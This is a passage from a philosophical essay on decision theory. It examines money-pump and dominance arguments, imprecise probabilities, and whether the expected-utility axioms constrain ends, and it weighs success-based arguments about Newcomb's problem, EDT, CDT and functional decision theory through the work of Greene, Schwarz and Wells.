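The money pump does not show that circular preferences are irrational in themselves. An agent loses money because she both has such preferences and chooses in a certain way, so she has reason to change one or the other. If the axioms are tools, this is an important gap in the case for transitivity, because she could avoid the loss by being resolute instead.

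### Avoiding sure loss by another rule

An agent can avoid all dominated strategies without calculating expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, rival theories reject expected utility theory's utilities, its probabilities or its way of combining them. One way to reject its probabilities is to replace single numbers with ranges, known as *imprecise probabilities*.

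Suppose an investor can say only that a new company's chance of surviving the decade is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8. Someone offers her two bets, one after the other. The first wins her $15 if the company fails and loses her $10 if it survives. The second wins her $15 if it survives and loses her $10 if it fails. If the chance of survival is 0.1, the first bet has an expected value of $12.50 and the second −$7.50. If the chance is 0.8, the first has an expected value of −$5 and the second $10. Since she has no view about which figure is right, it seems she may accept or refuse either bet. But if she refuses both she gets nothing, and if she accepts both she is certain to gain $5.

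| Plan | Company survives | Company fails | Single probability of survival at which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both bets | $5 | $5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only the first | −$10 | $15 | Below 0.4 |
| Accept only the second | $15 | −$10 | Above 0.6 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | None |

She can avoid the dominated plan without settling on a single probability. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, which identifies the plans that are permissible given an agent's imprecise probabilities and lets her pick any of them. Here it excludes refusing both bets, because accepting both is better at every probability in her range. Each of the other three plans is best at some probability in the range, so she may pick any of them. She could use a further principle to choose among them. If she wants the highest worst-case expected value, she will accept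 both bets. If she thinks it is wrong to profit from the company's failure, she might accept only the second.

The last column of the table shows what "as if" means here. If she accepts only the second bet, she behaves like someone who puts the chance of survival above 0.6. But she didn't base her choice on that estimate, and she would still say the chance is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8. She must avoid only the plan that is inconsistent with every single probability she could assign.

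Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that arguments from dominated strategies constrain what an agent does but not how she decides. She need neither write down a precise probability and optimize nor use Dynamic Strong Maximality. Someone might still prefer the orthodox method because it is a simpler way to avoid sure losses, but then her preference depends partly on simplicity, and she would need a reason to care about that.

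### Whether the axioms limit what a person may want

Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, distinguishes two views of how expected utility theory describes reason. Gauthier takes the theory to express the idea that reason has only an instrumental role. On the other view, which Hampton finds suggested in Savage, the theory describes the form of good reasoning and is not instrumental. Gauthier's view is hard to defend if the axioms rule out some of the things a person might want, because a theory that is only about means should work for any ends.

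An example that the economist Mark Machina published in 1989 seems to show that the expected utility axioms restrict what an agent can care about. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Her preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that if she likes two outcomes equally, replacing one with the other inside a lottery should make no difference to her. A coin toss between Abigail and Benjamin should then be exactly as good as a coin toss between Benjamin and Benjamin, which amounts to giving it to Benjamin. So to satisfy the axiom, she would have to stop caring about a fair draw.

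A defender of the axioms can reply that we have described the outcomes badly. "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Benjamin simply gets the treat", and the mother may give the first a higher utility. Her preferences then satisfy the axioms. But the woman with the betting tickets could also say that having A after turning down B is different from having A after turning down C, and then her preferences are no longer circular. If every such difference can count, no pattern of choice violates the axioms. To avoid this, we need a rule about which differences a rational person may care about, and that rule would limit her ends. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in the early 1990s against followers of Hume, who think that reason does not limit our ends.

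A better reply accepts the ordinary descriptions and argues that people who break independence serve their own ends badly. The economist Peter Hammond made the best-known case for this in 1988, using choices that come in stages. Suppose the mother's coin has come up for Abigail. The mother can now give Abigail the treat or toss again, and her own preferences favour tossing again. If she foresees this, she may pay a neighbour $1 to toss the coin once and hand over the treat, which she could have done herself for nothing.

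This looks like a purely instrumental argument for independence, but it depends on the mother's ends. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* distinguishes valuing uncertain prospects, like the coin toss, in their own right from valuing them only for the outcomes they may lead to. (Separability is the requirement, expressed by independence, that what happens in one state should not affect how we evaluate another.) If the mother values the tosses themselves, she can say that the $1 got her the best prospect open to her, given what she would want later, and we cannot show that this was a mistake. If she values only the outcomes, nothing she ultimately cares about is at stake in a second toss. She can give the treat to Abigail after the first toss, keep her $1, and go on ranking lotteries as before.

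So neither answer gives her a reason to adopt independence. The second is friendlier to expected utility theory, because if only outcomes matter, satisfying independence is at least one good way to avoid such losses. On the first answer, according to the same paper, we can't defend even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty. The paper makes its case using Maurice Allais's lottery choices from 1953, the most famous violation of independence, and points out that someone could make those choices while caring only about money, so redescribing the outcomes wouldn't make her choices consistent with independence.

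Hampton also argued, in other articles, that instrumental norms have the same kind of authority as moral ones. *Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998) replies that instrumental norms are no more problematic than the norms of deductive reasoning. This defence is reasonable, but it puts "take the means to your ends" in the same class as the laws of logic. That rule would then be a basic norm, even if every axiom were only a tool for following it.

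### Success as a foundation

Money pump arguments are one form of what Verbeek, borrowing a term from McClennen, calls *pragmatic foundationalism*, a way of justifying rules of choice. Its first claim is that a rule is correct only if it brings success by the agent's own goals, and its second is that such success is enough to make the rule correct. Money pump arguments rely on the first claim. Gauthier and McClennen also used the second when they argued for constrained maximization and resolute choice.

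Someone who turns down a certain $1 for a 10% chance of $100 will probably get nothing, but that doesn't make the gamble a bad decision. If we judge decisions by their success, "success" must therefore mean *expected* success. This weakens the argument that maximizing expected utility is justified by its success, because if we measure success by expected utility, expected utility maximizers do best by definition.

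Verbeek also discusses David Velleman's objection that picking a rule of choice for its success is itself a choice. We would need a rule to make that choice, so we would be assuming what we set out to justify. Verbeek thinks this objection is hasty, because someone who holds that a rule needs only to succeed will not accept that she must first believe, on other grounds, that it is correct.

The dispute then depends on whether action is like belief. A rational method of forming beliefs can still lead to some false ones, so perhaps a rule of choice can be rational without being the most successful. Gauthier denied the parallel. Someone in Stalin's Russia might know that her life would go better if she believed everything the party claimed, whatever the evidence. But no one buying a lottery ticket can know both that it will win and that buying it is irrational. Verbeek replies that success in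 action should be compared with the truth of a belief, not its usefulness, and that no one can recognize that a claim is true while thinking it irrational to believe it. I think he is right about the comparison, but it shows only that rational choices sometimes turn out badly, which a pragmatist who talks of expected success already accepts.

His examples of changing preferences are harder for the pragmatist. A boy who finds girls repulsive expects to feel differently in a year, and could prevent this by enrolling in an all-male military school. Someone considering an addictive drug expects that after the first dose she will no longer want to stop. The boy should let his preferences change, while she should avoid the drug. Since their preferences shift in the same pattern, we can't tell from the pattern alone which outcome counts as success. Verbeek concludes that success is one of several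 considerations that together support a rule, and that the most we can require is a justified belief that the rule won't fail in the circumstances.

This weakens money-pump arguments less, because an argument from sure loss requires only that one outcome be worse than another. The dealer's customer may have no best ticket, but having C and $1.50 less is still worse than having C.

### An argument that needs no dealer

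Williams (2023), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, defends means-end norms without assuming that anyone will exploit the agent. He calls an instrumental desire *apt* if its strength matches how good the result would actually be, judged by what the agent wants for its own sake. He measures a desire's inaptness by squaring the difference between its strength and the actual value of the result, and adds up the squares for all her desires.

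Suppose one ticket is worth 10 to her if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and another is worth 10 on tails and nothing on heads. She wants the first with strength 8 and the second with strength 6. Compare this with wanting them at 6 and 4:

| Strength of the two desires | Inaptness if heads | Inaptness if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | (8 − 10)² + (6 − 0)² = 40 | (8 − 0)² + (6 − 10)² = 80 |
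| 6 and 4 | (6 − 10)² + (4 − 0)² = 32 | (6 − 0)² + (4 − 10)² = 72 |

The second pair is closer to the true values however the coin lands, so the first pair is *aptness-dominated*. The second pair also matches the tickets' expected utilities for someone who thinks heads has a probability of 0.6. Williams shows more generally that, when there are finitely many possibilities, desires escape domination only if they match the expected utilities given by some single set of probabilities. He needs a further premise to say that these probabilities are the agent's own, namely that whatever plays the part of degrees of belief in her practical reasoning just is her degrees of belief.

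He arrives at CDT because he defines the value of an act by what *would* happen if the agent performed it. He notes that a different kind of "if" would support a theory closer to EDT, though not Jeffrey's version. A one-boxer could therefore accept the mathematics but reject his definition of an act's value.

It is also unclear how much the agent loses by being aptness-dominated. Both pairs of desires lead her to choose the first ticket over the second. She would lose money if she bought the tickets for 8 and 6, since together they always pay 10, but this again assumes that someone will sell them to her. Williams agrees that apt desires are useful, since an agent whose desires match the actual values will choose the better option. But he doesn't want to explain the value of aptness by its usefulness, any more than he would the value of true belief. His argument therefore rests on a non-pragmatic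 principle, accepted on its own merits, and he says he does not expect it to persuade a determined sceptic.

### What incoherence costs people

If the axioms are tools, we can also ask whether people who break them do worse in practice. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched the literature for evidence that they do. They looked at transitivity and other consistency rules, including the laws of probability and the requirement that people give the same answer to differently worded versions of a question. In the 107 articles their search on money pumps returned, they found no case of anyone repeatedly losing money through circular preferences.

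They found a little more on *preference reversals*. Many people would choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but would price the second higher. Suppose someone prices them at $3 and $5 and has $2. A trader sells her the second bet for $5, so she pays her $2 and owes $3. He swaps it for the first bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3. This clears her debt, but she has no bet and has lost her $2.

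Only four of 1,036 articles tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money in this way. In one experiment, the rate of reversals began at 33%, halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In a third, trading cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less common. So these people lost money at first, and most learned to stop. That fits the idea that coherence is a tool that people learn to use when they need it.

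Arkes and colleagues also emailed about 1,000 researchers in 2011 to ask for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. Those who replied suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought one new study among them deserved a closer look. Its participants had placed hypothetical bets that broke a law of probability, and an older study had found much the same with real money. Neither study tested whether people would keep betting this way once a trader exploited them.

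As Arkes and colleagues say, the searches can't show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have found none and been unable to publish. The searches also left much of expected utility theory untested. One covered "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the rule that adding a third option shouldn't reverse a preference between two others, and none of its 200 publications demonstrated harm. Despite its name, this rule is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

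Some findings seem to count against coherence more directly. Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 800 people in which participants who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the experimenters controlled for attitudes to risk. But the theory doesn't quite require people to maximize average earnings, since a consistent person may prefer a smaller payment now to a larger one later.

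Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared the consistency and accuracy of beliefs about prostate cancer screening among 125 academics, nearly all of them economists. They found zero correlation between the two, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs, so consistent beliefs can be badly wrong. However, the men's beliefs about the pros and cons of screening didn't explain whether they had taken the test, so the study provides little evidence of how much inconsistent beliefs would harm someone who acted on them.

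Circular choices can even help an agent. Arkes and colleagues describe a model of an animal choosing where to feed in winter, when it could starve or be eaten. At some levels of stored energy, its best choices between pairs of feeding sites run in a circle. A defender of transitivity can reply that the sites are only means, and that one choice is better than another because of the animal's chances of survival, which do not run in a circle. This reply supports transitivity as a condition on ends, but it gives up the claim that an agent should rank her means transitively whatever her circumstances.

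People can't be fully coherent. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have to compare nearly 4.5 million pairs to check that no two of them conflict. Philosophers including Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have extended the arguments from betting losses and accuracy to agents with limited minds, and argue that such agents still have reason to be approximately coherent. This answers the complaint that the standard is impossible to meet, but the arguments only concern losses that people could suffer, so they don't supply the evidence Arkes and colleagues were looking for, which was of people who had suffered them.

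## Judging decision theories by the results they bring

Arkes and colleagues searched more than a thousand articles for people who had lost money by being incoherent. Newcomb's problem requires no such search, because the description of the case implies that one-boxers nearly always end up far richer than two-boxers. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" This question is awkward for CDT if a decision theory is a tool.

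### The argument from riches

The simplest way to turn the taunt into an argument is to compare average winnings. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers can expect $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so one-boxing is rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that this assumes what it should prove. Those two figures are the expected utilities that an EDT agent calculates, and a CDT agent denies that rational people go by them. He thinks one-boxers do better to argue from the riches to whatever best explains them:

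1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice in the case and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem, and CDT gives irrational advice.

Both sides accept premise 1, since it follows from the predictor's reliability. CDT's defenders reject premise 2.

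Lewis answered for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). When they chose, there was no million for them to take, so they can't have gone wrong by failing to take it. "The riches were reserved for the irrational," he wrote. He was following Gibbard and Harper, who said that someone who predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxers, because their choice doesn't cause the money to be there.

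Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks it would be a mistake to read this as a complaint that the predictor persecutes rational people. The predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is rational. If a two-boxer thinks a rational act is one with the best effects, she should accept that rational people will end up poorer in this case.

Lewis hoped that one-boxers would at least agree that a predictor *could* make irrational people rich, whichever theory is correct. To persuade them, he needed a case in which they were the ones who missed out. So he imagined a predictor who promises the million to anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. By that standard, one-boxing is better if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, since the $1,000 is a thousandth of the prize. But this game is impossible:

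- If one-boxing were the irrational choice, the predictor would reward it. One-boxing would then make the million almost certain, and EDT would recommend it.
- If two-boxing were the irrational choice, the predictor would reward that, and EDT would recommend two-boxing.
- If neither were irrational, nobody would get the million. Two-boxing would then be $1,000 better, so one-boxing would be irrational after all.

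An EDT agent who knows which choice will be richly rewarded considers that choice rational, so she can never knowingly be in the two-boxers' position. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument ends in a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently deny that the riches prove anything and one-boxers can consistently disagree. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales also thinks the argument leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

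Wells is less willing to call it a draw. In a case he calls Bluecomb, the million goes into the opaque box if an observer judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is much richer because of better opportunities, not better decisions, since Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month and Green takes all the money available. EDT agents would take both boxes too, because they know their own eye colour and their choice is no further evidence about it. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and expects one-boxing from anyone whose brain has a certain property. One-boxers tend to have this property, and he thinks it explains their riches just as blue eyes explain Blue's.

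The comparison is imperfect. Eye colour has nothing to do with how someone makes decisions, but the brain property predicts one-boxing because it is connected with how the agent decides. If the property is just her habit of reasoning in a certain way, then saying that she is rich because she has the property is the same explanation as saying that she is rich because of how she reasons. Wells can still reply that by the time she reaches the boxes, she can no longer change what the scan found.

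Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls the two-boxers' reply the "opportunity defence" and argues that philosophers who accept the usual account of *Frankfurt cases*, named after Harry Frankfurt, are not entitled to it. In a typical case, a man does something of his own accord, unaware that a neuroscientist was ready to make him do it if he wavered. On the usual account, the neuroscientist deprived the man of any opportunity to do otherwise, despite never intervening. Two-boxers who reject this account can keep the defence.

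### Full and empty boxes in plain view

Gibbard and Harper also considered a case like the transparent version of the problem, in which the agent opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 too. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and 1,000 people of each kind play. The people in the first row leave the $1,000 if the opaque box is full, but take both boxes if it is empty. The people in the second row always take both.

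| | See a full box | See an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave the $1,000 | 990 people, who get $1,000,000 each | 10 people, who get $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| Would take both | 10 people, who get $1,001,000 each | 990 people, who get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

EDT agents belong in the second row, along with CDT agents. Greene concludes that the riches of one-boxers don't vindicate EDT, because its success doesn't carry over to this version. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe makes this point. Her friend Erica, who has won more by taking one box, asks why Chloe isn't rich. Chloe first says that the comparison is unfair, since Erica had more money in front of her. When this doesn't persuade Erica, Chloe reminds her of an earlier game with transparent boxes, where people who follow Erica's theory also take both boxes.

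The opportunity defence still holds after the change. Among people who saw the same thing, those who take both boxes do at least as well in each column, and $1,000 better when the box is full. The second row has a low average because 990 of its 1,000 people saw an empty box, which they could not change once they had seen it. But they saw an empty box because of what they would have done with a full one. Two-boxers compare people within a column, while their critics compare the rows because they think a person's column depends partly on how she chooses.

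Many people who one-box seem to have this second comparison in mind. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers followed EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They argued that committing yourself to one box makes it likely the million will be there. Schwarz thinks this is plainly right if you know about the problem in advance and can bind yourself, but then your later self carries out the plan without making a decision. To support one-boxing by someone who has not bound herself, the students need a reason to judge her act by the effects of something earlier.

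### Testing theories like medicines

Greene offers such a reason. He compares a decision theorist to an engineer who invents decision theories and a scientist who tests them. A pharmacist gives patients a drug and finds out how many recover, and she doesn't reject an effective drug because it conflicts with her first principles. Greene thinks we should treat decision theories the same way, and he calls a theory justified by its results a "success-first" theory.

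He takes the idea from Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to favour either answer, and if they pick at random they will match half the time. Most people say "heads", so they match more often. If 80% say "heads", for example, two people will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The rule "say heads" is hard to derive from axioms of rational choice, but Schelling thought that the best available rule is rational, however one explains it.

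Greene also appeals to our expectation that rationality helps people reach their goals. Physical weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep someone from her goals, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. If we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene had also argued that this link between rationality and success lets us use rationality to explain events. People whose way of choosing keeps costing them money are under pressure to change it, so given enough time and variety of circumstances, we should expect successful ways of choosing to spread.

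His experiments are thought experiments, and their results depend on what the experimenter chooses to vary. If she varies the *act*, she holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence, including what is in the boxes, so taking both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead. If she varies the *decision theory*, she gives some agents a theory that recommends one-boxing and others a theory that recommends two-boxing before the predictor examines them. The one-boxers end up far richer.

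Both experiments measure causal effects, so a person could accept CDT's emphasis on causes and still favour one-boxing. Greene thinks the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers is best understood as being about whether to test acts or theories, rather than how to define expected utility. EDT corresponds to another experiment, which varies the act but lets the prediction vary with it. That experiment measures a correlation, and it favours one-boxing only when the boxes are opaque.

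An agent's beliefs may not match what happens to her. In Nozick's original description, she has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but we can't infer from this how much money anyone gets, since the predictor may be a fraud. Greene's next step is therefore to have the experimenter write down every part of the agent's view of the situation that matters to her choice, and then imagine a situation in which that view is accurate. If she is 99% confident in the predictor, the imagined predictor is right 99% of the time. Greene calls this imagined situation an *idealized experimental resolution*, and notes that philosophers already rely on one whenever they say that one-boxers tend to be richer. The experimenter then works out how well each kind of agent does on average in that situation and picks the theory with the best average.

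Greene puts three conditions on a fair test:

| Condition | Why he requires it |
|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs are accurate | A flu treatment isn't at fault if it fails to cure people who only think they have flu |
| She has unlimited power to calculate | Otherwise the test measures how well a theory suits slow or hurried people, which is a separate subject |
| Rewards don't depend on which theory she uses | If someone poisons every patient who takes a drug, the deaths tell us nothing about the drug |

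The third condition rules out a demon who kills followers of CDT. It allows Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to the choice it expects, whichever theory leads to it.

Greene also applies the method to the *smoking lesion*, in which a single condition tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer. Susan believes this, and would enjoy smoking. Neither her decision nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition. So in the idealized case, the condition must be equally common among agents whose theory tells them to smoke and those whose theory tells them to abstain. The abstainers therefore give up a pleasure without lowering their rate of cancer. The test favours smoking and counts against plain EDT, which recommends abstaining.

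The method also gives an answer in a case where Death predicts which of two cities a man will travel to and waits for him there. Nearly everyone in this case dies, whatever theory they follow. But suppose, as Ahmed proposed in 2014, that the man can pay $1 to let a coin choose the city, and that Death can't predict the coin. Half of those who pay survive, so we should want a theory that recommends paying. It is less clear that CDT recommends it, because going to either city after a coin toss seems to have the same effects as going there without one, except that it costs a dollar more.

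So a successful theory should recommend smoking, paying for the coin, and one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem. Greene finds no existing theory entirely satisfactory. McClennen's resolute planner, for instance, takes both boxes if she hears of the predictor only after it has made its prediction, because she had no chance to form a plan.

These experiments show which theories bring the best results, but not that a choice is rational because a successful theory recommends it. Greene needs that as a further premise. Parfit would reject it, as he rejects Gauthier's, because he already accepts that being rational can be a hindrance.

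### Predictions made before the agent existed

Greene himself also states a limit to judging decision theories by their results. Suppose the predictor studied an agent's parents and made its prediction before she was born. No theory she adopts can affect what is in the box. Greene says that an experiment on this case would test whatever produced the agent, not whether she chooses rationally.

This may disappoint people who were drawn to his method because one-boxers get rich. Suppose one predictor examines agents the day before they are born, another examines them as adults, and both are right 99% of the time. One-boxers will be equally rich in either case. But if we vary only the theory an agent adopts during her life, the contents of the box prepared before her birth stay the same, and a theory that recommends one-boxing costs her $1,000.

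Greene has a principled reason for stopping there, which is that a theory shouldn't be credited with money it did nothing to bring about. He lets Susan smoke for the same reason. If he counted the riches of one-boxers whose predictor acted before they were born, he would be counting a correlation, and he would have to explain why Susan shouldn't count the good health of people who don't smoke. But his reason is close to that of two-boxers, who say that the agent's *choice* does nothing to bring about the million. Greene says the same of the agent's theory when the prediction was made too early for the theory to affect it.

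An FDT agent one-boxes with either predictor, because a prediction of her algorithm's output depends on that output no matter when the prediction was made. Greene suggests FDT might solve some problems that earlier success-first theories face, though he thinks experiments like his should decide whether it does.

### Whether FDT wins on fair problems

The main argument for FDT, which Soares developed with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, is that agents who follow it do better. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents get more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT agents in the smoking lesion, and more than both in a case of Parfit's, where a man is stranded in the desert and a passing driver can tell whether he would pay for a lift once he was home. A CDT or EDT agent would have nothing to gain by paying once he was home, so he wouldn't pay. The driver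 foresees this and leaves him in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so he gets the lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that "FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT (and often better)" in all "fair" problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. They limit the claim to fair problems because someone could always invent a case in which FDT agents do badly, such as one where a demon punishes them.

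In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it covers whatever the agent's behaviour is evidence for, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. If it covers only what her behaviour influences, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because her winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. He grants that FDT may do better on some reading in many, though not all, fair problems. But he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT, so CDT agents have no reason to accept it as the test.

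He also uses blackmail to show that FDT's advantage depends on whom we count. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret, and exposure would be as bad for the victim as losing $50,000. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and he is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent refuses to pay, and a CDT agent pays:

FDT agent's average loss: 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

CDT agent's average loss: 0.99 × $1,000 = $990

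FDT agents lose less on average because the blackmailer usually leaves them alone. But among people who receive a threat, an FDT agent loses $50,000 and a CDT agent $1,000. Schwarz thinks the second comparison is the relevant one, since someone who is being blackmailed can't choose not to be. In his own version, the blackmailer asks for only $1, and he says it would be insane to refuse. Such a small demand makes refusal look especially foolish, but it also makes it less clear that FDT recommends refusing. If exposure is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent will refuse only if the blackmailer makes a mistake in fewer than about one in a million cases, because otherwise the rare exposures would lose her more than she saves by not paying.

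Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count the threats an agent avoids, as long as she avoids them because of her own dispositions. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its whole life would count them. Schwarz then gives a case in which FDT goes beyond the agent's own dispositions.

In the case, called Procreation, a woman is deciding whether to have children. (Schwarz tells it about himself.) She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would much rather exist miserably than not exist. She also has reason to think that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz gives no numbers, so suppose her life is worth 100 to her without children and 60 with them, and never existing is worth 0. There is a 90% chance that her father followed FDT, and if he didn't, he would have had children anyway. An FDT agent compares the two recommendations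 that FDT could make:

FDT recommends having children: 60, since she exists either way

FDT recommends not having children: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

So she has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in her place notes that she already exists, compares 100 with 60, and stays childless. In this case FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents.

A reader of the post replied that the story could not happen if father and daughter were certain to choose alike. The father would have had children only because his own father followed FDT, and so on back to a first ancestor who had no such reason and so would have stayed childless. The reader argued that if father and daughter are only likely to choose alike, FDT still lowers the agent's chance of never existing, and so does better. Schwarz answered that he had always meant the correlation to be imperfect, and that he could see no meaningful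 statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

Among the people who exist and face this choice, CDT agents are better off than FDT agents. A family of CDT agents who all faced it would die out after one generation, while a family of FDT agents would continue. This counts as a success for FDT only if we compare families and include people who would never be born among those who do badly.

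Greene's method leads to Schwarz's conclusion here. The father made his choice before his daughter existed, so her theory can't have influenced it. If we vary her theory and hold his choice fixed, she exists in both cases, and she gets 100 rather than 60 by following a theory that recommends staying childless. So someone who justifies FDT by its good results can't rely on Greene's experiments to support it in general.

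Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Procreation is unfair because the outcome depends on what someone else did. That restriction may be reasonable, but they would need to explain why it rules out a father's choice and allows a predictor's, since FDT treats both as depending on the agent's algorithm. They could say that the predictor was trying to predict what the agent would do, whereas her father was only deciding for himself. That would preserve the claim about fair problems, but FDT would still recommend having the children.

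Schwarz doubts that we need FDT to get most of its benefits. Suppose an agent and her clone are under arrest. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. But suppose she cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own. Her silence then cuts their total from ten years to two if the clone is silent, and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses, so she can stay silent while following CDT. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would rather face exposure than pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks problems like that practically never arise in a world like ours.

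### Giving everyone the same opportunities

If two-boxers are poor because they had worse opportunities, a fairer test would give everyone the same opportunities. Wells tries to construct such a test and claims that EDT agents do worse on it.

Wells starts with EDT agents' reluctance to learn certain things. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem can look inside the opaque box for free but must pay a fee to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, she would pay up to $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000 to avoid looking. Wells finds this strange, but he doesn't count it as a defeat for EDT, because when the fee is small, EDT agents still end up richer than CDT agents.

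In his main case, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems pointless, as she gets the same box either way. But a predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light according to both the forecast and the contents:

| | Predictor expected her to take the box for free | Predictor expected her to pay for it |
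|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | Second coin toss decides |
| Box holds the bill | Second coin toss decides | Light off |

She may look at the light for free before she decides about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose she follows EDT, looks at the light, and thinks the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected that, and the table shows that the box must then hold the cheque. She can work out the expected value of each act in the same way:

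| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 for certain | ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 = $2,667 |
| Light off | ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 = −$3,667 | −$4,000 for certain |

Whatever she sees, she will pay for the box. But before she looks, she doesn't want to pay for it. The first coin is fair, so paying for the box has an expected value of −$2,000, and taking it for free has one of $1,000. She knows that if she looks, she will pay $3,000 for the box, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. On average she loses $1,000.

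A CDT agent looks at the light. She knows that nothing she does will change what is in the box, so she takes it for free and gains $1,000 on average. If the two agents play every month, the EDT agent gets steadily poorer and the CDT agent steadily richer. Wells asks EDT's followers, "why ya poor?" He argues that the EDT agent can't blame her opportunities, because the same fair coin determined the contents of both agents' boxes before the predictor did anything.

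An EDT agent could avoid the loss if she could bind herself in advance to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind herself either and yet makes money, so this inability can't explain why the EDT agent does worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with equal opportunities. He says Wells's example can be read as four problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, though usually because they have better opportunities. He also argues that in another case, CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer.

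In Wells's example, which theory does better depends on whether we start counting before or after the agent sees the light. Among people who have seen that the light is on, those who pay for the box gain $3,000 on average and those who take it for free gain $2,667. Among people who have seen that it is off, those who pay lose $3,667 on average and the others lose $4,000. EDT agents therefore do better in each group, because the box is more likely to hold the cheque for people who would pay. But the light is on for only a quarter of the people who would pay, and for three quarters of those who wouldn't. When we combine the two groups, the people who pay lose $2,000 on average and the others gain $1,000.

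## Why results alone cannot pick a decision theory

In Wells's example with the light, followers of EDT and CDT can agree on every figure and still disagree about whose theory did better. Several writers think something like this happens whenever the theories conflict, and that any method of scoring decision theories by results already favours one of them.

### Scoring needs a comparison

Suppose Alice follows EDT, takes one box and wins $1,000,000, while Beth follows CDT, takes both and wins $1,000. To credit Alice's theory with her million, we need to know how she would have done without it. If we hold fixed what was in her boxes, she would have won $1,001,000 by taking both, so her theory cost her $1,000. If we instead compare her winnings with the $11,000 that people who take both boxes can expect to win, her theory gained her $989,000.

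CDT agents make the first comparison when they choose, and EDT agents make the second. So the argument is circular, because we can't tell which theory brings better results until we have picked a comparison, and the theories disagree about which one to pick.

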